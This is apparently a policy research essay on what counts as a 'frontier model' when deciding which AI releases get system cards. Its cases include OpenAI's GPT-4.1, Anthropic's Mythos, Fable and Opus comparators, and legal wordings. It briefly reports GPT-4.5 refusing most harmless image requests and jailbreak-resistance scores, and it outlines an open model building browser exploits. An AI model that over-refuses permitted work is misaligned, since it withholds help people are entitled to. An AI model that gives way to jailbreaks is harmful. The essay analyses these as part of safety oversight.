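By February 2025, OpenAI had narrowed its 2023 wording without pointing out the change. In its update for the AI Action Summit in Paris, it wrote that it "regularly publishes system cards for new frontier AI systems". That statement would not cover GPT-4.1 if it was not a frontier system, and "regularly" allows some exceptions even for frontier systems. But OpenAI's examples included the cards for DALL·E 3, Sora and Operator, so a government official could fairly have concluded that OpenAI used "frontier" to cover most of its major products.

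OpenAI made a third statement on the day it declined to publish the card, in a report for the G7's voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, which is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The OECD's website dates the report, *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), to the evening of 15 April. In it, OpenAI wrote that it publishes system cards "for our frontier models and other significant launches", and named GPT-4.5 among the examples.

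Under that wording, OpenAI would have to show that GPT-4.1 was neither a frontier model nor a significant launch. The second claim is hard to defend because the announcement calls GPT-4.1 "a significant step forward in the practical application of AI". OpenAI was also about to withdraw GPT-4.5 from the API, on 14 July, and recommended GPT-4.1 as a cheaper model with similar or better performance on many key capabilities. Developers who took that advice moved from a model with a detailed system card to one without a card.

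A later sentence in the report to the G7 supports OpenAI's case more strongly. OpenAI wrote that it "typically" releases cards for significant launches that "advance the frontier of capabilities or that present novel net-new risks". Heidecke's explanation in May uses the same two criteria, with o3 as the measure of the frontier and new modalities as the likely source of new risks. OpenAI had therefore published the standard before he gave his explanation, but only the day after GPT-4.1 came out.

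Of the three statements, the one from October 2023 supports Adler best, because GPT-4.1 was a new AI system and OpenAI deployed it. But that statement described OpenAI's practice and did not say that the company would publish a card for every future system. It is fair to say that OpenAI departed from what it had led governments to expect in 2023, and that it had already begun to narrow that expectation by February 2025, but it is much harder to show that it broke a specific promise.

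### Other criticism

Adler made a similar complaint about the new Preparedness Framework, in which OpenAI had dropped an earlier promise to run safety tests on fine-tuned models, meaning models that it or others had trained further for a particular purpose. CyberScoop quoted him as saying that people could disagree about whether such tests are needed, and that removing a commitment was better than keeping it and ignoring it. But he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had backed off. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) quotes him as "overall happy" with the update.

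Goldman and Kahn also spoke to Miranda Bogen, director of the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objected that OpenAI and other companies had used technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse to withhold safety evaluations of recent, powerful models. A company needs some rule for deciding which releases deserve a full report, and any rule that excludes a model will look like an excuse to somebody, which weakens her objection. But it is more persuasive about GPT-4.1 than it might be in general, because OpenAI did not settle on a rule.

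Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI, was concerned less with the model's capability than with who would use it. OpenAI had promoted GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o, its most popular model with businesses, so he expected many businesses to switch. He thought OpenAI should have considered this when deciding what to publish. OpenAI did not address how many people would use GPT-4.1 in any of its explanations.

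Mowshowitz thought that GPT-4.1 itself was fine "for all practical purposes", since stronger models were already available, and he assumed that OpenAI's safety testers were busy with o3 and o4-mini. But he disliked having to assume this. OpenAI had not said whether GPT-4.1 had the same safeguards as its other models, or whether they worked as well. He also noted that a cheaper and faster model can create new risks, because some kinds of misuse become practical or profitable only when the price falls. He would have settled for one sentence saying that OpenAI had run its usual tests and that the model had passed.

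That seems a reasonable minimum. It would have taken OpenAI almost no effort, and nobody would have had to agree on what a frontier model is.

### What the Safety Evaluations Hub added

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) covers four kinds of test, all of them on text: whether a model refuses requests for prohibited content, whether it resists jailbreaks, how often it gets facts wrong, and whether it follows instructions in the right order of priority when they conflict. eWeek reported these scores for GPT-4.1, where 1 is the best possible result:

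- 0.99 for avoiding prohibited content;
- 0.96 against jailbreaks written by people;
- 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test;
- 0.40 for accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions;
- 0.63 for accuracy on PersonQA, the test of facts about people.

The first score appears to come from OpenAI's standard set of requests. If so, it is less impressive than it looks. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* notes that OpenAI's recent models all do very well on that set, which is why the company also has a harder one. The PersonQA result falls between those for o1 and GPT-4.5.

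The StrongReject score is the one a developer would most have wanted in April. For each harmful request, OpenAI takes the 10% of known jailbreak techniques that work best and measures how often the model stays safe against them. GPT-4.1 stayed safe less than a quarter of the time, and eWeek noted that o3 and GPT-4o mini did better. OpenAI therefore had information worth giving to the businesses building on GPT-4.1, even though the score doesn't make it a frontier model or a dangerous one.

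OpenAI can update the Hub after a launch, which is an advantage over a system card. But OpenAI called the scores a "snapshot" and a subset of its tests. It advised people to read them alongside each model's system card and Preparedness assessments, and GPT-4.1 had no system card. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025) added that OpenAI runs the tests itself and chooses what to share, although the same is true of most of a system card.

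Judging by the GPT-4.5 card, a card for GPT-4.1 would most importantly have added the Preparedness results on biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks and on the model's ability to act on its own, along with the risk rating from OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. It might also have included findings from outside testers such as METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI told the G7 that it gives general information about training data in its system cards.

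A system card would probably have covered images too. OpenAI advertised the GPT-4.1 family as "exceptionally strong at image understanding", but the Hub tested only text. OpenAI had tested GPT-4.5 on requests that combined text and pictures. GPT-4.5 was as good as GPT-4o at avoiding unsafe answers (0.99 for both), but it complied with only 31% of the harmless requests, compared with 96% for o1. Nobody could have learned of this overcaution from text scores, and there was no equivalent figure for GPT-4.1.

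GPT-4.1 underwent further safety testing later in 2025, when OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's models. It was one of four OpenAI models included, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*. The tests covered deceptive behaviour, jailbreaks, false statements and conflicting instructions.

OpenAI now documents many releases smaller than a new flagship. The updates listed on *Deployment safety*, the website where it collects its cards, include an image classifier and an October 2026 update to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI covered GPT-6.1 Terra in an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card, and it could have similarly covered GPT-4.1 in an addendum to the GPT-4o card.

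## The case for comparing a model with its developer's own best

When Heidecke compared GPT-4.1 with o3, he was relying on an argument that he did not spell out, and it is better than the GPT-4.1 episode might suggest. It goes roughly like this:

1. A developer has tested its strongest model for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and has put safeguards on it.
2. If that model is safe enough to release, a weaker one with the same safeguards should be too, because the stronger model can do anything dangerous at least as well.
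3. Testing takes time and skilled people, and a developer has a limited supply of both.
4. The developer should therefore spend its testing time on models that exceed the level it has already tested. On the developer reading, those are its frontier models.

Zvi Mowshowitz used the first half of this argument in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, his review of the card for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026. Anthropic had already tested a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz reasoned that if Mythos Preview did not trigger the extra precautions in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (its counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework), Opus 4.7 shouldn't either.

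The claim that testing time is scarce is plausible but easy to overstate. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) calls such assessments "resource-intensive" and expresses the hope that less demanding automated tests could first identify the models that need them. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with a full card for each launch, so a large developer can evidently document two releases in two weeks.

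Another advantage of the developer reading is that a company can run the same tests on both models. Before launching GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI replaced its old jailbreak test with a harder one in which the attacker adapts over a long conversation. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI also ran the new test on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and found a large improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 and a smaller one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

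A developer can also test a version of its own model with reduced safety training, to measure what the model can do even on tasks it would normally refuse. Anthropic did this when it tested how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a simulated covert influence campaign, and found the model slightly less capable than Claude Mythos 5.1. A competitor usually has only the public product to work with. If OpenAI tested Fable 5's hacking skills through the public product, it would partly be testing a different model, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Opus 4.8 answers some of the risky queries instead. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, so comparisons across companies are possible, but they require competitors to cooperate.

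### Where the argument can fail

The public benefits from this argument only if the developer has documented the stronger model. OpenAI had not yet published the o3 card when it released GPT-4.1, so readers had no baseline. A missing card can also leave later models without a baseline. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) lists GPT-4.1 nano, which never had a card, as the predecessor of gpt-5-thinking-nano.

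A documented baseline can still be wrong, and its ratings can change. Anthropic said it found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes while developing Mythos Preview. It did not think they posed significant safety risks at that level of capability, but said the same rigour would not be enough for more capable models. Anthropic later rated the alignment risk of Claude Opus 5 as very low, partly because it had given Fable 5 the same rating and Opus 5 showed "no new concerning alignment properties". By 1 September, it had raised its general estimate of that risk to low. If the doubts behind that change apply to Fable 5, they presumably apply to Opus 5 as well, but somebody who read only the Opus 5 card would not know about them.

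The new model also needs the same safeguards as the old one, and capability scores can't show whether it has them. For example, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but only Fable has extra safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic released Fable to the public and gave Mythos to a small number of trusted partners.

Limiting who can use a model is a safeguard that a public release removes. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public because of cybersecurity concerns (Quartz, 2026), while anyone could use Opus 4.7. A weaker model that anyone can use may well lead to more misuse than a stronger one limited to a few vetted partners. This is easy to overlook in step 2, where "safe enough to release" has to mean safe enough to release to the same people.

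Training can also make a weaker or newer model behave worse, regardless of its capability. OpenAI's gpt-5-main was worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate speech, and the difference was statistically significant. With production safeguards off, Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests less often than any other model Anthropic tested alongside it.

The word "weaker" is also ambiguous, because a model can be weaker overall but stronger in one dangerous area, as GPT-4.5 was on persuasion. Opus 5.5 belongs to a lower tier than the Mythos models, yet it matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in its card, and its AI research skills were equal to or slightly better than that model's. On chemical and biological risks it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below Anthropic's threshold for help with novel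 weapons. Someone judging Opus 5.5 by its tier would have been right about biology but would have underestimated its cybersecurity skills.

OpenAI sensibly used a different baseline for each danger when it assessed GPT-5.4 Thinking. It treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry, as it had treated GPT-5.2 Thinking, and in cybersecurity, as it had treated the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. High is a level at which the Preparedness Framework calls for additional safeguards. A comparison with GPT-5.2 Thinking alone would have missed the cybersecurity rating.

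The argument also holds only when the tested model is stronger than the untested one. OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations on gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that gives gpt-5-thinking more computation for each answer, because it considered the existing results "strong proxies". That may be reasonable for refusals, since the underlying model is the same, but those results would be a poor way to estimate how much more the model could do with the extra computation.

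### Best released or best internal model

A developer's "own best" could mean the best model it has released to the public or the best one it has. Opus 4.7 was a frontier model by the first standard but not the second. It was the most capable Claude model available to the public, but Anthropic described it as "less broadly capable" than Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz agreed that Opus 4.7 did not advance the frontier, but only "if one includes" Mythos Preview.

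Strong models can stay out of public view for months. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had held Mythos back for four months. In December 2026, Anthropic published charts that include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published data on an unreleased November model of its own.

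If the comparison includes internal models, Anthropic could release something much better than Fable 5.2 and still call it below the frontier, as long as it trailed the November model. A company that always had a stronger model in the laboratory would never count as releasing a frontier model. The September 2023 clause seems to allow this. Companies would also have an odd incentive to train a better model and keep it internal so that they could avoid reporting on the public one.

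The internal comparison has some merit, because a developer that has thoroughly tested its best internal model knows more about the risks of weaker ones. Ignoring that knowledge when deciding what to test next would be wasteful, but a private test result can't replace a public report.

On this argument, a better comparator would be the strongest model the developer has tested, safeguarded *and reported on*. Suppose a developer's best public model scores 100, a restricted model with a system card scores 115, and an internal model with no public documentation scores 130. A new public model at 120 would need a card because it exceeds the documented level. One at 110 would not, provided it was no stronger than the restricted model in any dangerous domain and had equivalent safeguards. Using the internal model as the comparator would exempt both new models, while using the best public model would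 require cards for both.

A developer could document the baseline model without releasing it. Anthropic published a card for Mythos Preview without releasing the model to the general public, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes notes on the report's coverage of unreleased models.

### Comparators in 2026 system cards

Developers have not settled on one comparator, and Anthropic has used several in the same year.

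| Card | Main comparator | Could the public use the comparator? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking, with GPT-5.3-Codex for some tests | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6, "our previous frontier model" | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview, "our most capable model" | No |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Every model Anthropic had trained | Some of them |
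| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5, the "most capable general-access model" | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, by domain | Opus 5 only |

Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, Anthropic seems to have switched from comparing each new model with the best one it had to comparing it with the best one it had released. The switch made little practical difference, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same capabilities underneath their safeguards, and Anthropic still used Mythos 5 to judge Opus 5's AI research skills. Anthropic made both comparisons when it launched Fable 5. It wrote in the card that the underlying model was the most capable it had ever trained, and in the announcement that Fable 5 surpassed any model it had "ever made generally available". Both statements can be true, but only the first ranks the model above Anthropic's internal ones.

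When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it already had at least one of the unreleased models shown in its charts, the one from August. But it assessed Opus 5.5's dangerous capabilities mainly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 had a system card and was available to vetted users, so it is close to the documented baseline that the argument needs.

OpenAI's comparisons serve a somewhat different purpose. It wanted the previous model in the series as the main baseline for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and chose GPT-5.2 Thinking because there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking. Similarly, in 2025 it compared gpt-5-main with GPT-4o, although it called o3 its "prior frontier reasoning model". Comparing a model with its predecessor is a good way to check whether an update has made anything worse. But the predecessor may not be the company's best model, so the comparison may not show whether the new model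 exceeds the level already tested.

These cards can't show how often developers use a comparator to justify publishing nothing, because a model left out for that reason has no card. Anthropic, at least, used the baseline argument for Opus 4.8 and still published a full card, as it did for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.

### "New frontier models" in Amodei's November essay

The comparator matters for more than documentation. On 30 November 2026, Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described several limits on Anthropic's own models and proposed principles for legislation. Three of the limits depend on some idea of the frontier:

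- Anthropic paused the general release of "new frontier models" because its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for "more capable models".
- It delayed full internal deployment of "a frontier model" while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- For 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

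Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the first two passages, and Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the third. None of them defines a frontier model or gives a comparator. (Johnson also describes the release pause as lasting six weeks, but The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) attaches that figure to a separate delay in pretraining the next model.)

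The purpose of each limit suggests what Amodei meant. The release pause makes most sense if "more capable" means more capable than the models Anthropic has already released. If the comparison included the unreleased November model, Anthropic could release anything slightly weaker during the pause, and its classifiers would have to handle models they were not ready for. The 14-day wait makes more sense with internal models included, because its purpose is to stop each new model from immediately speeding up work on the next. A model weaker than one the researchers already use would speed them up very little. So Amodei quite possibly used the developer reading throughout, with a different version of "own best" for release and for research. He may instead have meant the whole industry's frontier, which the quoted wording does not rule out.

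His legislative proposals raise a further difficulty. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes one that would require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training "a new frontier model" or deploys one internally. When training starts, there is no finished model to test, so the company would have to predict whether the new model will beat its previous best one. Another proposal, for a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, covers models with "significantly greater capabilities" but doesn't specify how much greater.

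Lifland estimated that such a waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, but generously assumed that it would apply to every incremental improvement. If small improvements did not count as significant, and each model were compared with the one just before it, a company could make a long series of small improvements without ever having to wait. Comparing each model with the last one that had gone through the full process would prevent this, and the same fix would work for system cards.

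### One strong model and its weaker relatives

Critics of the developer reading can object that one very strong model exempts all of a company's other models. In 2026, for example, including the Mythos models in the comparison would have exempted at least Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, which were among Anthropic's main public products.

A defender can reply that the strong model's card already covers the worst case. If Anthropic has reported how much Mythos Preview could help an attacker, readers have an upper limit for Opus 4.8, and a second report would mostly give smaller numbers. This is a good reply for severe risks that depend on raw capability, as long as the developer has checked each dangerous domain, but it is much weaker for risks that depend on access, safeguards or behaviour, because the worst case for a restricted model may not cover use by the general public.

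The reply also assumes that people use the weaker models separately from the strong one, which isn't always true. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a query on certain risky topics, Anthropic passes it to Opus 4.8. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Fable 5's safety therefore depends partly on how Opus 4.8 responds to these queries. A rule that compared models with Mythos Preview would not have required Anthropic to publish anything about Opus 4.8.

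## The case for comparing a model with the industry's best

The argument for the industry reading starts from what people can already get, and not, like the argument for the developer reading, from what a company has already tested. Suppose anyone can pay for a model that helps with breaking into computer networks, and a second company then releases one that is slightly worse at it. Attackers gain very little, because they can carry on using the first model, even if the second is the best its maker has ever built. But if a release lets people do something that no existing model could do, defenders have a new problem, whoever made the model. A developer should therefore report on releases that introduce a new capability, and the bar should be the same for every company.

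Zvi Mowshowitz reasoned roughly this way when he judged GPT-4.1 to be fine because stronger models were already available. A supporter of the industry reading can also accept that a company that is always in second place never owes a report, since none of its models add much to what people can already do.

The industry reading can also close the loophole for developers that have a stronger unreleased model. If a release is compared with the best model on the market and beats it, it is in scope regardless of what else its developer has built.

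### Capabilities that people could not get before

The argument is about what the public can obtain, which differs slightly from how a model ranks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a test that shows the difference (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief* for 11 November). Epoch gave the Firefox browser's recent security fixes to GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download. Such fixes usually reach users after a delay. GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from the fixes and built webpages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. It compromised six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, without human help, though Epoch could not get the same result with Chrome.

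GLM-5.3 was not the industry's best model, even at hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* for 23 October that it scored 160 on Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 171. They put the best downloadable models six to seven months behind the best closed ones. Yet attacks of this kind had previously taken a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a stronger model. GLM-5.3 put them within reach of far more people, which is what should matter under this argument, but it would still not count as a frontier model under the industry reading.

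A supporter could fix the comparison by limiting it to models that the same people can already use. The restricted Claude Mythos Preview would then not raise the threshold for a model that anyone can download. Safeguards would also matter, because the public can't really obtain a capability that a company's filters block. This version fits the argument much better than a plain ranking, but it would be harder to apply because someone would have to judge what people can get out of each existing model in practice.

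### Three ways to word the comparison

The July 2023 White House clause covers only models "more powerful" than the industry frontier. Companies and governments have since used two other wordings, and both cover more models.

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which came out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, records promises by AI companies to publish safety frameworks such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Sixteen companies signed at first, according to TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit*, and others joined later. The commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". In ETO's copy of the text, every reference to AI models means frontier models in this sense, so the definition determines which models the commitments cover.

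The European Union's AI Act uses almost the same words, with legal force. It defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" (the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu). A general-purpose model with such capabilities counts as posing systemic risk, and its developer has extra duties on cybersecurity and reporting. Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, lists "indicators and benchmarks" among the tools for judging capabilities, and a model trained with enough compute is presumed to qualify. The European Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This means a regulator can overrule the developer's ranking of its own model, which a voluntary commitment leaves to the signatory.

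The third wording adds a time lag. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members include OpenAI, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. The Forum had the same definition in September 2024.

The Forum adopted this definition for purposes related to membership, not to decide which models need a system card. It deliberately made the definition broader than the state of the art so that more companies could contribute to its work. OpenAI's role in founding the Forum did not commit it to documenting every model that meets the definition, and critics who cite the definition against OpenAI should acknowledge this. The definition does show that a group of leading developers found a broader meaning of "frontier" usable for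 at least one purpose.

### Ties, near-ties and order of release

Suppose the best model on the market scores 100 and came out two months ago. The best model that has been widely available for a year scores 85. The three wordings then sort new models as follows:

| New model's score | Exceeds the best | Matches or exceeds the best | Beats all models out for 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 | In scope | In scope | In scope |
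| 100 | Out | In scope | In scope |
| 98 | Out | Depends on what counts as a match | In scope |
| 88 | Out | Out | In scope |
| 80 | Out | Out | Out |

Most of these rows have real examples from the autumn of 2026. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's general index with 169 points. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had 168, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 each had 166. If these scores were exact, only one of the two leaders could have exceeded everything on the market when it came out. The other would have only equalled an existing model, so the July wording would not require its developer to report on it, even though the two models were equally capable.

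In theory, a developer could exploit this by letting a rival go first. The incentive seems weak because companies very much want to be seen in the lead, but a developer that came second by chance would still benefit. The wording "match or exceed" solves the problem for exact ties but not for near-ties. Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind the leaders, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as a match.

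The comparator in the Seoul and European wordings is also a group, "the most advanced models", and people disagree about how large it is. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, listed seven frontier models from seven companies, including Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4 alongside GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Sexton was explaining the term to lawmakers, not interpreting the Seoul text. Still, a company's model could equal the weakest on that list and fall well short of the strongest, and it is unclear which one it has to match.

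Under the Forum's wording, the order of recent releases hardly matters, because a model that a rival launched last week doesn't count toward the bar. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so the lag would usually put the bar about 14 points below the leader. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September 2026, more than ten points behind the best models in Epoch's October ranking, but it would probably have passed, because GPT-5, which had been out for just over a year, has a score of 150.

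The main drawback of the lag as a reporting rule is that it would cover a fast, cheap model that brings nothing new to the market, just because the model beats last year's best. But the lag also has an advantage. By the time a model has been out for a year, many people have tested it, so a developer can find out the threshold long before launch.

The July wording was easier to apply when the White House wrote it. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led its index for roughly a year after March 2023, so the companies signed their commitments during the longest lead on record. The next longest, by o1, lasted a little over three months. In July 2023 everybody knew which model was the most powerful, so the drafters had little reason to specify how to measure power or how to treat a tie.

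### Three rankings in one month

"Overall more powerful" requires a single ranking, and in November 2026 three evaluations of the two strongest public models gave three different results.

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's general index. Epoch also tested both on work its own staff do. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and that no model met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Later that month, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, law, biology and cybersecurity, but called it bad at software engineering.

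So a developer looking for the industry's best model could have found support for Fable 5.2, for GPT-6.2 Astra, or for a tie.

In November, the general index failed to separate two models that performed very differently on Epoch's work tasks. The previous round of tasks, in October, had produced the opposite mismatch. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to planning research, with one attempt at each and about the same background information that a new employee would get. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the score is the share of the requirements for a human employee that a model's work met. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, but on the general index Epoch gave GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being the more capable of the two.

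This doesn't make the index wrong, because eleven tasks from one organisation are a small sample, and skill at making a clean chart has little to do with the dangers that a system card describes. Hong and colleagues also warn that 65% does not mean a model is 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because it may be meeting the easier requirements. But a company deciding whether its model was "overall more powerful" than a rival's would get a different answer from each measure, and the White House, the Seoul signatories and the Forum did not say which measure to use.

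### How a capability index combines benchmarks

The most obvious way to make one ranking out of many tests is to average the scores. The company Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge in its Intelligence Index (Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). An average is easy to understand, but every model must be run on the same tests, and the result depends on each test's weight.

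Epoch uses a method from educational testing called item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

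A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The expected score rises towards 100% for stronger models and falls towards zero for weaker ones. Two benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore distinguishes more clearly between models with capabilities near 145.

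Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published and in-house scores. It makes no assumptions about who built a model or how much compute went into it. The numbers have no natural unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two. To be included, a model needs at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90%, since scores near zero or 100% are little help in distinguishing models.

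The formula also shows roughly how much a small lead matters. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI where the weaker model is expected to score 50%, a model one point ahead on the index is expected to score about 55%, and a model five points ahead about 74%. When Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November with 174 points, five more than GPT-6 Astra, it was fairly clearly ahead in general capability. The one-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol means very little by comparison.

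Epoch gives each score a range, and the ranges of neighbouring record-holders often overlap. In its data on past record-holders, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 (90% range 142.6 to 147.3), and OpenAI's o3, released about two weeks later, scored 147.1 (145.3 to 148.5). o3 was probably the better model, but anyone applying the July clause to it would have had to decide whether a probable lead was enough.

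Epoch can now quantify that doubt. It gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, even though their rounded scores are the same. A scope clause could use such probabilities, for example by treating a new model as a match for the leader unless there is at least a 95% chance that the leader is better. Claude Opus 5.5 would then match GPT-6 Astra, but Claude Fable 5.1 would not. If the clause instead covered only models with at least a 95% chance of being better than the leader, neither GPT-6 Astra nor Opus 5.5 would qualify when compared with the other. Statistics can't determine which rule to use, so whoever writes the clause has to decide whether it covers a model when the comparison is uncertain.

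The European Commission's research centre has published a proposal for applying the "match or exceed" test in the AI Act. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* recommends applying principal components analysis, a technique that finds the combinations of scores along which models differ most, to a diverse set of benchmarks. This gives one or a few capability measures for comparing a model with the most advanced ones. Like Epoch's index, the method assumes that models good at one thing tend to be good at most others.

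### What one number leaves out

That assumption is roughly true, and it is why the indices are useful at all. The exceptions matter for safety reports, though, because a developer has to document particular dangers. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, broke Epoch's index down by subject soon after GPT-6 Astra appeared:

| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
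|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks | 166 | 164 |
| Software engineering | 164 | 167 |

Astra's score of 170 in mathematics was a record and more than made up for its deficit in software engineering. In May, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) had already found the software advantage in most generations of Claude models, although the weakness in mathematics may be shrinking. A company that valued software skill most would have ranked Fable 5.1 first.

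In September, the same two models tied at 53 points on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-6 Astra led by 59% to 52% on Terminal-Bench, a test of using a computer through typed commands (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so Fable 5.1 must have led on other tests. GPT-6 Astra also came first on AutomationBench-AA, which tests business workflows. Artificial Analysis had just added that test to the index and switched to a newer version of Terminal-Bench. Without those two changes, Fable 5.1 might well have been ahead. The choice of tests was reasonable, but under the July wording it could determine whether a company must publish a report.

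Several other things can move a score without any change in the model's underlying abilities:

- **Effort.** Users can set how long GPT-6 Astra thinks before it answers. On a later version of its index, Artificial Analysis scored the model at 57 on the highest setting and 43 on the lowest.
- **Safeguards.** Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 "with fallback", which presumably means that a weaker model answered some of the risky queries, as happens with Fable 5. If so, the score describes the product more than the model underneath.
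- **New data.** Epoch refits its whole index as results arrive. GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 in Lee's analysis to 169 in late October, and Fable 5.1 from 164 to 166.
- **The benchmarks themselves.** In October, Epoch graded one benchmark as verified and three as flawed, and had too little information to judge four more.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists further limits. Developers may publish only their best results, which Epoch counters by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards. They can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes the index overestimate those models. A highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very good in its own field, so a model built for biology or hacking could be the most dangerous of its kind and still rank low on a general index. If it isn't general-purpose, it might not meet any of the three wordings anyway.

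Under the argument from new capabilities, an overall ranking is the wrong measure. A model that trails others in mathematics but leads them in hacking has a new capability, and a report should cover it. The Forum's definition comes closest to allowing for this, because a model can qualify through high-risk capability assessments instead of ordinary benchmarks. The Seoul and European wordings might allow for it too, if "match or exceed the capabilities" applies to each capability separately. The July clause is harder to read that way because it contains the word "overall".

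Ranking models separately for each danger would bring back some of the measurement problems on a smaller scale. Epoch's cybersecurity index has GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied, and Mantell and Stewart caution that some of its scores are based on only a few tests. Even so, separate rankings are less likely than a single average to miss a danger, as OpenAI's separate baselines for GPT-5.4 Thinking showed.

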